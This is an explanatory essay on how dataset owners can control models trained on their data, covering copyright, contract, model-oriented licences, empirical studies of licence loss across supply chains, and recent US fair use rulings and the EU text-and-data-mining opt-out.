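# Licensing training data for machine learning: protection before distribution or enforcement during deployment

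## What does a data licence control, and when can it be enforced?

A data licence sets the terms on which the owner of a dataset lets others copy and use it. Picture agencies, publishers, hospitals and universities all grant such licences, some for a fee and some in return for a promise about how the recipient will behave. A licence can rest on copyright, contract or both. The rightsholder is the person or body that owns the copyright or related rights in the data.

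Data licences have long governed who could have a copy of the data and what they could do with it. Training a model on the data produces a separate file, which keeps working after the developer deletes the data and which other people can copy without ever seeing the data. The main difficulty in licensing data for machine learning is determining whether the owner's terms also cover the model. Owners have tried to deal with this at two points, before they distribute the data and later, when somebody runs the model.

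### From the archive to the model

Suppose an archive holds 200,000 photographs, and its staff have written an annotation for each one describing what it shows. The archive licenses the collection to a university for non-commercial research.

The rights in a dataset of photographs can have different owners, because one person may have taken the pictures, another scanned them, and an archive selected, sorted and described them. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), a large audit of the licences attached to AI training datasets, notes that the makers of a dataset can hold copyright in new content they create for it. The archive can license only the rights it has, which may include copyright in its annotations but not in the pictures. The photographers may hold that copyright, or it may have expired if the pictures are old enough.

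The next stage is distribution, when the archive sends the files to the university. From then on, the university has a copy on its own machines, where the archive cannot monitor it. The university trains a model on that copy and then deploys the model, which means putting it to use. Each use is called inference. Finally, the university may pass the model on. If it publishes the model for anyone to download and run, the model is called open-weight, and strangers can adapt it and build it into their own products.

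*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes eight stages in the machine-learning supply chain, including the creation of the works, the assembly of the dataset, three rounds of training and the release of the model. The stages branch and loop, a different organisation may carry out each one, and a choice made at one stage can change the copyright liability of somebody several stages away. *Rethinking Data Protection in the (Generative) Artificial Intelligence Era* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2025) notes that one person can leak a dataset, another can steal a model and a third can misuse its output. An archive that keeps its files secure may therefore still find that a model trained on them is in circulation.

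### What training does to the photographs

Annotated photographs can feed two kinds of model. A classifier takes a new picture and returns a label; a generative model can take a caption and return a new picture. In both cases training is the process that adjusts the model's numbers until it performs well on the data. Those numbers are the weights, and they make up the model. For a classifier, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence*, write the aim of training as follows:

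minimise over θ: (1/N) × Σ L(Φ(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one photograph, yᵢ its correct label, N the number of photographs (200,000 for the archive) and θ the full set of weights. Φ(xᵢ; θ) is the answer the model gives with those weights, and L is a penalty that grows as the answer gets worse. The training program takes a handful of photographs, works out which way each weight must move to lower the penalty, and moves each one slightly that way. It repeats this a very large number of times, taking another handful each time.

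Training on each photograph therefore changes a great many weights slightly, and these changes add together. Someone who knows only the total of a long column of figures cannot work out any single entry, and someone who has the weights is in a similar position. The size of the model file also suggests this. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, quote the former head of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, who described compressing 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, while an ordinary digital photograph uses three bytes for the colour of a single pixel.

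At inference, the computer calculates an answer from the input and the model's weights, without consulting the dataset. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and a separate rule picks one. Lemley and Cooper write that one can point to the particular ones and zeros that make up an ordinary file, but generally cannot do this with a model. Even the engineers who built the model usually do not know what it has retained or where.

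Some works survive training more or less whole. Lemley and Cooper describe an experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. Given a snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the model generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book, with a 99.2 per cent match. Most of the differences were formatting and American spelling. The same procedure applied to Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, another book in Llama's training data, produced only invented prose. Researchers call the first result memorisation, which means that training has made one particular sequence far more probable than any alternative. Estimates of how much training text language models memorise range from 0.1 to 10 per cent, and each applies only to the models, data and extraction method used to produce it.

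If a rightsholder can extract a work from a model, that is good evidence that the weights encode it, but a failed attempt proves little because a different prompt might have succeeded. Nobody can query a model for everything it has memorised, as *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) points out, so the archive cannot get a full list of its pictures that the weights encode.

### Copyright binds everyone, contract binds those who agreed

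The classic statement of the difference between copyright and contract comes from *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg*. ProCD had spent over $10 million compiling more than 3,000 telephone directories into a database. It sold consumers a disc for about $150, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial use, and charged businesses more. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer edition and resold the listings online. An American federal appeals court held him to the licence, even on the assumption that the listings were not protected by copyright. Judge Easterbrook (1996) called copyright "a right against the world", whereas contracts generally affect only their parties. Someone who found the disc in the street would not be bound by the licence, but copyright would still limit their freedom to copy ProCD's search program.

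The university is in roughly the same position as Zeidenberg, while the archive's position depends on which kind of right it has. If the photographs are in copyright, it has a claim against anyone who copies them without permission, subject to exceptions such as fair use in the United States and the text and data mining exception in the European Union. If they are out of copyright, its licence is only a contract, and a third party who obtains the photographs without agreeing to it is free to use them. In the EU, the database right, created by a 1996 directive, partly fills this gap. A maker based in the EU who has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can forbid others to extract a substantial part of them. Like copyright, this right applies even to people who have not agreed to a contract, but it does not require originality. The United States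 has no equivalent.

*No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer who accepts a non-commercial or academic-only clause can be liable for breach of contract even where a copyright exception would have excused the copying. It is a position paper, and not all American courts agree with this argument.

The disagreement concerns preemption, the rule in section 301(a) of the US Copyright Act that cancels rights under state law, including some contract rights, if they are equivalent to copyright. *Contractual Control over Information Goods after ML Genius v. Google*, a guest post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, counts more than 300 federal opinions on whether the rule reaches contracts. The majority approach follows Judge Easterbrook's opinion in ProCD, which distinguishes a private bargain from a right against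 the world. The federal appeals court in New York has adopted the other approach, under which a contract claim fails if it rests only on a promise not to reproduce or distribute a work, because that promise adds nothing to copyright. Even some who accept the result in ProCD find its reasoning weak. Thomas Field doubts its distinction when the same contract binds every possible buyer. Much the same doubt applies to a standard licence on a public download page.

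The dispute over copyright preemption has now reached training data. In 2024 a federal district court held that copyright law preempted X Corp.'s claims against Bright Data, a company that scrapes public posts (collects them automatically) and sells them as datasets (Skadden, *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case*, 2024). But in March 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), a federal court in California found no preemption of Reddit's contract and tort claims against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over scraping for training, and let them proceed in state court. Anthropic renewed its preemption argument in state court in August 2026, and Reddit answered that its claims contain elements beyond copyright (Daily Journal, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing*, 2026). An archive could make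 the same argument, since a promise not to sell products built on the photographs goes further than a promise not to copy them.

### Three people the archive might want to stop

The unlicensed copier is an image company that runs a scraper over the archive's public website and takes all 200,000 photographs with their annotations. The company signed no agreement, so unless a court treats the website's terms of use as a contract, the archive has to rely on copyright or the database right. The archive also has to notice the copying.

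The university becomes the licensee who exceeds the terms when it sells a product built on the data. In principle this is the archive's best case, because it knows the other party and holds a signed agreement, but much still depends on the wording. *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019) proposed a set of standard terms, called the Montreal Data License, that separates a right to do research from a right to commercialise the model. Under the research right, the licensee may use the trained model only to evaluate that research. If the archive's licence mentions only "non-commercial research" and not the model, the university can reply that it sold a model, not the photographs.

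The downstream user is a firm that downloads the university's open-weight model. It never held the photographs or dealt with the archive, so the archive has no contract with it to enforce. The firm copied only the weights, so copyright helps the archive only if the weights themselves count as a copy of the photographs. In that case, as Lemley and Cooper explain, downloading the weights to a company server makes a further copy, even if the model never generates anything infringing.

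Courts have disagreed on whether a trained model can count as a copy of works in its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics that also appeared in its output, while the High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of photographs from the picture agency Getty Images. American courts had not yet faced the question by the summer of 2026. Cooper and Grimmelmann maintain that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it under copyright law. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) disputes this inference, arguing that existing attacks for reconstructing training data do not necessarily show whether the model contains a copy. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a functional approach and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. The archive would then have to argue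 its case photograph by photograph, and it would probably lose on most of its 200,000 photographs.

The university cannot close this gap through the terms it attaches to the model. Open model licences have traditionally not covered rights over training data, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), so a rightsholder may still bring a claim and the downstream user carries the risk. According to the same paper, weights are also unlikely to qualify for copyright, which requires a human author. If the archive obliges the university to release its model for non-commercial use only, the university may therefore have neither a copyright nor a contract to enforce against a firm that downloaded the model from someone else's website.

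### The two points of control

Legal claims follow misuse, but technical measures can act sooner. Protection before distribution covers any measure the owner applies to the data, or to access to it, before a copy reaches the user. The simplest is encryption. An image archive, for example, can encrypt its files and give the key only to licensees. Other methods alter the pictures themselves. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys aggressive alterations meant to block unauthorised use. Unlearnable examples, which look almost unchanged to people but spoil a model trained on them, have the same purpose.

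Deployment-time authorisation requires permission to run a model, or to use the part of it that a dataset shaped. Jiang and colleagues describe models that work well only for users with a valid key. If a model has an expert module, a separable part trained on one dataset, the dataset's owner could lock that module and leave the rest of the model open. A developer can also keep the weights on its own server and sell answers to queries, which lets it refuse customers, though a determined customer can train an imitation on the answers.

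These measures differ in which of the three parties they stop. Encryption stops the scraping company, which collects only scrambled files, but not the university, which needs the key for its research and has ordinary photographs once it has used it. Nor does encryption stop the downstream firm, which never wanted the photographs. A keyed model does stop the firm, but the university has to build the lock, and the university may be the party in breach. A company that scraped the archive has no reason to build one.

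## What do data licences say about trained models, and are they followed?

Many dataset owners post their files on a public website without encryption or locks and expect users to follow the attached licence. They often borrow that licence from another field. The MIT and Apache licences were designed for software, and those from the non-profit Creative Commons for works such as text, music and photographs. Their conditions concern copying, adapting and distributing a work.

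*They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives more than 40 licences a clarity score out of four. A licence lost marks if its terms did not cover steps such as training and generating output, or models offered as an online service. The MIT licence scored 1.5, and CC BY-NC, the Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, scored 2.5. Only OpenRAIL-M, a licence written for models, and nine licences that Duan and colleagues had drafted themselves scored full marks. The scale favours the licences they drafted, but the lack of terms on models in other licences is easy to confirm by reading them.

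Even the familiar phrase "non-commercial research", which the archive used for its photographs, is ambiguous. *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* gives the examples of a company paying an employee to do fundamental research, a university's technology transfer office patenting what its academics produce, and a firm training a model for a charity and then wanting to reuse it for paying clients. It is also unclear when to judge the use, since a project can begin as research and end as a product. The paper reviewed one distributor that had dealt with this, the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies language data to researchers. It required any non-member whose work led to a commercial product to join as a for-profit member and pay before releasing the product.

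### The Montreal Data License

The terms of the Montreal Data License extend to models trained on the data. The licence defines a trained model as one whose weights "embody insights from the Data", and the owner grants or withholds six separate rights.

| Right | Reuse of the trained model | Use of its output | Giving the model to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | No | No | No |
| Research | For research only | For research only | No |
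| Publish | For research and publication | For research and publication | Yes, on the same limits |
| Internal use | Yes | Inside the organisation only | No |
| Output commercialisation | Yes | Yes, including for customers | No |
| Model commercialisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The paper's worked example is a database of past share prices. A firm with only the benchmarking right can train several models on the prices to see which predicts best, but must then delete the trained weights. The internal-use right lets it trade its own money on the predictions. It needs the output right to sell predictions through an online service, and the model right to sell copies of the model.

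If the archive had granted the university only the research and publication rights, the university could not have argued that it sold a model rather than the photographs. The terms would also have required the university to restrict anyone who received the model to the same uses, but that restriction would have bound the downstream firm only as well as the university's own terms did. Few owners have adopted the licence.

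### Non-commercial, share-alike and behavioural terms

CC BY-NC allows anyone to copy and adapt a work, with credit, for non-commercial purposes. It is a copyright licence, so its conditions apply to training only if copying a work for that purpose needs the owner's permission, which varies by country. Where permission is needed, the owner still has to show that the ban on commercial use of the work extends to commercial use of a model trained on it.

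Duan and colleagues tested what such a ban covers. They built ModelGo, a program that encodes licence terms as logical rules and applies them to a description of how a model was made. They used it to check two ways of making money from a combination of two real language models, both released under non-commercial Creative Commons licences. The program reported a breach when the developer sold access to the combined model, but not when the developer sold text the model had generated, because the licences have no rules on generated work. ModelGo was set to read the licences as broadly as possible, so a court could well find fewer breaches. The owner of a dataset may also have a weaker claim than the owner of a model, being a step further from the sale.

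Share-alike licences require anyone who adapts a work to release the adaptation on the same terms. The rule clearly prevents anyone from repackaging a share-alike collection of photographs and selling it under stricter terms. According to *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses*, the requirement may also extend to a larger dataset that includes the photographs. It is highly uncertain whether it extends to model weights, because that depends on whether a model counts as a derivative work of its training data. If it did, anyone who trained a model on Wikipedia and published the weights would have to use a share-alike licence.

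OpenRAIL licences allow most uses, including commercial ones, but forbid a list of others, such as surveillance or medical decision-making. OpenRAIL-M, the version for models, adapts the Apache licence and has terms on training, imitation by other models and online services. The model's developer chooses the licence, so it contains a data owner's conditions only if the developer includes them. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports that people used one licence generator to create more than 300 customised licences of this kind within a year, while tools for detecting breaches were "severely lacking".

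### A non-commercial dataset inside an Apache model

A chain of models that Duan and colleagues use as an example began at Stanford in 2023. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) describe making a dataset of 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500. They started from 175 examples written by people and had OpenAI's model text-davinci-003 generate the rest. They then fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's language model, on the dataset. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. They prohibited commercial use of the resulting model, partly because LLaMA's licence was non-commercial and partly because OpenAI's terms barred customers from developing competing models. Tatsu Lab, the Stanford group behind the project, published the dataset under CC BY-NC, with a notice that models trained on it should not be used outside research.

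Other people later cleaned the dataset, and Duan and colleagues record the cleaned version as CC BY-NC too. In 2024, TUDB-Labs used it to fine-tune Llama 2, which succeeded LLaMA and has its own licence from Meta. TUDB-Labs released the resulting *MixLoRA* weights under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use.

Each condition was lost at a different point. OpenAI's ban on competing models was a contract term that Stanford had accepted as a customer, and it did not bind people who only downloaded the dataset. Stanford put its research-only condition on models in a notice beside the dataset's CC BY-NC licence, which has no such term itself. The licence that the MixLoRA team chose for its weights left this condition out. The team's model card, the page that describes the model, names the dataset but not its terms.

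People who run MixLoRA are more likely to encounter Meta's terms than Stanford's. Meta requires anyone who distributes a derivative of Llama 2 to supply a copy of its agreement, and the MixLoRA card prints only the Apache notice. But MixLoRA is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only when added to Llama 2, so anyone who wants to run it must also obtain Llama 2. Meta asks people to share their contact details before they can download it from its page. Nobody needs the Stanford dataset to run MixLoRA, so Stanford has no similar opportunity to present its terms to users.

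Whether any of this was unlawful is disputed. Duan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, argue that violations can spread to downstream models and are hard to repair because nobody knows all the dependencies. They also set out the opposing view, that developers can disregard model licences because copyright in models is uncertain, nobody has to follow terms they never accepted, and a model trained on another model's output is not a derivative of it. The point about acceptance is the strongest for a team in MixLoRA's position, at least against OpenAI's terms. It is weaker against a copyright owner, whose rights do not depend on agreement.

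### How often the terms survive

Developers need to know a dataset's licence to follow it, but the sites that host datasets often omit or mislabel it. *The Data Provenance Initiative* examined 1,858 datasets in 44 collections, working with legal experts to trace each dataset to its source and find the licence its creator had chosen. On the code-sharing site GitHub and on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models and datasets, more than 70 per cent of the licences for popular datasets were unspecified. When Hugging Face did show a licence, 66 per cent of the labels analysed put the dataset in a different use category from the one its creator intended, often a more permissive one. Tracing the datasets to their sources cut the unspecified share to about 30 per cent, so many of the missing licences could be found.

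A correct licence label can still mislead if the dataset contains other people's data. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, built an AI agent called AutoCompliance that finds a dataset's licence, identifies its sources, and repeats the search for each source. They ran it on 3,612 popular datasets and it found 17,429 linked items, including datasets, websites, software and AI models. The agent could find licence terms for fewer than half of these. Of the 2,852 datasets whose own terms seemed to allow commercial use, only 605 (21 per cent) still did once the agent took their sources into account. It also counted 9,905 cases in which someone had redistributed data against the terms of its source. In 8,268 of these, the terms did not permit redistribution at all.

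Kim and colleagues tested the agent against lawyers on 216 datasets. Its lists of sources overlapped 81 per cent with a reference list agreed by legal experts, compared with 64 per cent for the lawyers. The agent took 53 seconds and cost $0.29 per dataset, while a lawyer took 40 minutes and cost $207. The agent still made a fair number of mistakes. The 21 per cent figure also reflects a cautious legal view, in which every restriction on a source carries over to anything built from it. These restrictions include the terms of any AI model that generated some of the data, as an OpenAI model did for Alpaca.

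Two studies followed licences from datasets through models to the applications that use them. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that in 35.5 per cent of steps from a model to an application, the application's developers had replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains of one dataset, one model and one application to check whether the dataset's licence category still appeared at the end. In 62.3 per cent of the chains, at least one of the three items had no declared licence.

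In the remaining chains, permissive licences such as MIT and Apache survived from dataset to application 95.1 per cent of the time. No category with stricter conditions reached 7 per cent. Share-alike terms survived in 739 of 15,678 chains. Developers trained 89 models on wukong100m, a dataset whose terms prohibit commercial use and derivatives, and none of the models kept those restrictions. Most of the losses occurred between the dataset and the model, where data owners most need their terms to carry over. Behavioural licences survived that step about half the time but rarely survived from model to application. Of 321 applications built on StarCoder, a code-writing model with such a licence, 314 dropped it.

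The 95.1 per cent figure does not show that people obey permissive licences, because many developers choose Apache or MIT by default. The last label in a chain will therefore often match the first even if nobody has read the dataset's terms. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) tested compliance more directly. Permissive licences usually require people to include the full licence text and any required notices when they redistribute the work. Among GitHub applications, 74.2 per cent did so, compared with 2.3 per cent of datasets and 3.2 per cent of models on Hugging Face. Such omissions can matter in court. Jewitt and colleagues cite a 2023 decision in which the Court of Milan held that a company had lost its permissive software licence by breaking the terms, so its commercial distribution was an infringement.

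These studies can only follow what developers disclose. Only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and nobody knows whether the other developers are more or less careful about licences. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) relied on the same declarations when it linked 12,180 GitHub projects to 3,988 language models and 708 datasets. The studies also count changes of licence label, but a changed label is a breach only if the original condition applied to the model. Jewitt and colleagues advise owners who need downstream users to comply to add contract terms or control access, because labels alone will not ensure that their conditions are passed on.

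### When the owner withdraws or relicenses the data

An owner can stop distributing a dataset or offer it on new terms, but neither step affects copies that people already have. What they may do with those copies depends on the licence they received. Rights under the Montreal Data License are perpetual and irrevocable unless the owner specifies otherwise, although a licensee who breaks the terms loses those rights. An owner who kept that default and later chose stricter terms could apply them only to new recipients.

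Changing a software licence can achieve little, because people can keep using the code released under the old one. When the company behind Terraform, a tool for managing cloud computing, changed the tool's licence, more than 140 companies moved within six weeks to OpenTofu, which volunteers and rival firms built from the earlier code. An old version of a dataset is even easier to keep using than old software, because it needs no maintenance.

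Sometimes the person who publishes a dataset has no right to license it. Books3 contained 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik and circulated under an MIT label. The label gave users no rights because the books' rightsholders had never granted any. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents rightsholders, forced the dataset's withdrawal. By then, according to Jewitt and colleagues, developers had trained models on it, including Anthropic's Claude, Meta's LLaMA and BloombergGPT. The withdrawal made Books3 harder to obtain but did not change those models.

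It also did not settle liability for earlier copying. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors, a federal judge held in 2025 that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, so the surviving claim concerned the company's copies of the books rather than its trained model. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

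Books3 was also part of The Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. Jewitt and colleagues classify The Pile as having no declared licence, yet their 2026 study traced it through models to 2,139 applications. The developers of those applications may never have seen The Pile, and taking down one of its components does not alert them. An owner who wants withdrawal of the data to affect trained models has to write that into the licence from the start. The Montreal benchmarking right does this by requiring the licensee to delete the trained weights. Without such a clause, a licensee who trained a model within the terms can keep using it after the data is withdrawn.

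## When does the law require permission to train?

A developer needs a licence only if training without one would break the law or an agreement. If the law already lets a company train on the archive's photographs, and the company can get the files without agreeing to any terms, the archive's licence does not bind it. The company may still buy a licence, perhaps for well-ordered files or to avoid a lawsuit, so buying one does not prove that a developer needed it.

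Training nearly always involves copying, because a developer downloads the works, stores them, and makes further copies while cleaning them and feeding them to the training program. Copyright owners control copying in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, so the main legal question in each is whether an exception covers these copies. Where one does, only a contract can still require the developer to get permission.

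### The four fair use factors

American law has no exception written for machine learning. Developers rely on fair use, a defence that they have to prove and that judges apply case by case. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose and does not simply replace the original.
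2. The nature of the copied work. Creative works get more protection than factual ones.
3. The amount copied, compared with the whole work.
4. The effect on the market for the work, including markets that the owner might reasonably enter later.

Judges weigh the factors together, and a commercial user who copies whole works can still win. In the AI cases so far, they have relied mostly on the first and fourth factors.

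### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, became the first federal appeals court to rule on whether AI training was fair use. The case concerned legal research. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions. The opinions are not under copyright, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short statements of each point of law in an opinion, linked to the passage that supports it. The archive's collection would have the same structure if its photographs were out of copyright and its staff had written the annotations.

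Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to sell a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from judicial opinions. It already had about ten million opinions but needed examples of questions matched with good and bad answers. Thomson Reuters argued on appeal that it refused Ross a licence and that Ross then obtained the material through a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee's summary in *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content*.

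According to the court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions. The drafters labelled the passages great, good, topical or irrelevant. They used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the passage they labelled great was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross converted the memos into a machine-readable format and trained its program on them. The program therefore learned from both the Westlaw editors' wording and their judgement about which passage supported which point. The finished search engine returned only passages from opinions, so Ross's customers never saw a headnote.

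The ruling covers far fewer headnotes than the drafters used. An expert for Ross examined 2,830 headnotes and said that the matching memo questions closely resembled them but differed significantly from the opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the three sets of texts and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 headnotes. In February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters on those headnotes without a trial and rejected Ross's fair use defence, and Ross appealed.

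Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to the opinions to have copyright of their own. The Third Circuit disagreed, because the editors had chosen which point each headnote would cover, which facts to include and how to phrase it. Ross also argued that training differs from republishing. The court accepted that training was an intermediate step that arguably made the use slightly different, but it called the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Ross had copied to build a legal research service, and Thomson Reuters already sold one. Ross's advertisements compared the two products directly, its executives hoped that theirs would be a substitute, and some law firms did switch. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

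The court also considered a second market, in which Thomson Reuters could sell headnotes as training data. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes its finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters was already training its own products on the headnotes, and the court did not think the lack of licences to outside companies disproved the market's existence. The headline of Mills's article suggests that any licensing market defeats fair use, which goes further than the ruling. In summarising its reasons, the court relied on the originality of the headnotes, Ross's aim of competing directly and the similarity of the two purposes.

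The ruling may also have limited reach because Ross's AI was not generative. It could find existing text but not write any, a point the court stressed. Even so, copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the court's reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026) argues for a wider reach in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a group that lobbies for rightsholders. Part of the ruling does carry over easily to generative AI. At least in the Third Circuit, developers can no longer assume that copying during training is harmless because users never see the copies.

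The Authors Alliance, a non-profit that supports authors who want their work to circulate widely, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine and did a disservice to fair use. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea, since protecting the sentence would in effect protect the idea. The merger objection is serious for headnotes, because Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's own language and there may be few accurate ways to state a rule of law. It is weaker for the 2,243 headnotes in the case, which Judge Bibas picked out partly because the copied wording differed from the opinions. That difference shows there were at least two ways to make each point, though the doctrine could still apply if there were only two.

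Ross, which no longer operates as a business, has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

### Bartz and Kadrey: training on books

Most of the large lawsuits over generative AI are in California and New York, where the Third Circuit's decision is not binding. In the same week of June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled that training language models was fair use on the facts before them, but they disagreed about piracy and about what counts as harm to authors.

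In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup treated acquiring books and training on them as separate uses. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. Judge Alsup held that training was fair use and called it highly transformative. The plaintiffs had complained that models would produce a flood of competing books, which he compared to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same. He held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use because it only changed their format. The claim over the pirated copies remained, and Anthropic later settled it.

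On this reasoning, a developer who buys one copy of each book does not need a licence to train on them, and the publisher earns the price of one copy. The reasoning is less useful to a developer when nobody sells copies. For example, an archive that keeps its best scans offline can still require a contract before handing them over.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the Llama models. Meta had downloaded books from pirate libraries, but Judge Vince Chhabria considered the downloading together with its purpose, training, rather than as a separate wrong. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), a case report from a site that follows these lawsuits, explains that because he found the use highly transformative, the authors had to win decisively on market harm. They had almost no evidence of it, and Llama would not reproduce more than 50 words of any of their books.

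Judge Chhabria nevertheless rejected the schoolchildren comparison. One person can use a language model to quickly produce an enormous number of competing works, and he thought this "market dilution" could defeat fair use in many cases. The thirteen authors suing Meta had barely argued the point, so his ruling gives Meta a defence only against them, and later plaintiffs can learn from it what evidence to collect.

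No appeals court has ruled on fair use in either case. The appeal over the *Bartz* settlement, described in Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*, concerns which lawyers share the fees. In June 2026 the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* asked Judge Chhabria to authorise an appeal, as MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reported. They argued in part that courts had already reached different answers.

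### Is a lost licence fee a harm?

The judges also disagree about whether losing the fee for a training licence counts as harm to the owner. Suppose the archive charges one dollar per photograph for training, and the image company takes all 200,000 without paying. The company owed the archive $200,000 only if its use was not fair, and the court is assessing market harm to decide whether the use was fair, so counting the fee as harm assumes the answer. If courts always counted it, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case, because a critic who quotes a poem could also have paid for the quotation.

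American courts faced this problem in 1994, when the federal appeals court in New York considered the oil company Texaco, whose scientists photocopied articles from research journals. The court agreed that a lost fee cannot always count as harm, and counted only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The fees in that case counted because publishers had already set up a clearing house to sell photocopying licences. In the same year the Supreme Court held that a songwriter has no protected market for licensing parodies, since few authors would license mockery of their own work.

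Both California judges refused to count lost training fees as harm. Judge Alsup wrote that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to that market, and Judge Chhabria held that lost fees for a transformative use are not a harm the law recognises, because the argument would be circular. Judge Bibas had counted such fees in *Ross*. In 2023 he wanted a jury to decide whether Thomson Reuters would ever sell its headnotes as training data. By 2025 he found those doubts unpersuasive and identified data for training legal AIs as an obvious potential market (quoted in Sookman, 2025). He did not think it mattered whether Thomson Reuters had used the data that way itself. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticised him for treating the fourth factor as supreme, which the Supreme Court no longer does, but thought the finding of harm might be reasonable because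 Ross had set out to replace Westlaw.

A court could accept both positions by counting lost licence fees only when the new product does much the same job as the original. The California rule covers transformative uses, and the Third Circuit thought Ross's use was hardly transformative. The result in *Ross* also probably did not depend on the licensing market, because a cheaper rival that takes Westlaw's subscribers harms Thomson Reuters even if nobody sells headnotes as training data.

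Each paid licence is evidence that a market for training rights exists, so a developer who pays one publisher may weaken its own defence against the next. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in a May 2025 report. It thought the fourth factor should count against unlicensed training where licences are available or likely to become so, but not where obstacles make licensing impossible. Developers reply that they often pay for access or to avoid litigation. A deal for a live news feed is weak evidence that training on old articles needs permission. A price paid for training rights alone, on data the buyer could already obtain, would be better evidence of a market for those rights.

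A refusal to license is also ambiguous. Thomson Reuters argued that Ross acted in bad faith by going to LegalEase after the refusal. According to Sterne Kessler, a law firm that followed the appeal, Ross answered that bad faith is irrelevant and that, under Supreme Court precedent, a denial of permission does not weigh against fair use. An owner who refuses to sell to competitors may still actively sell to everyone else.

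### The European Union's opt-out

In the EU, whether training requires permission depends less on judges' views of the market. The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions make copies for text and data mining in scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone make copies for text and data mining for any purpose, including commercial training, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right. Both articles require whoever does the mining to have lawful access to the works, and both are exceptions to the database right as well as to copyright.

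Commercial training is therefore allowed in the EU unless the owner opts out, so an owner who wants to sell training licences must opt out first. For material on a public website, the directive gives machine-readable means as the appropriate way to do this. Since August 2025 the AI Act has also required providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs. The next section covers which signals work and whether crawlers respect them.

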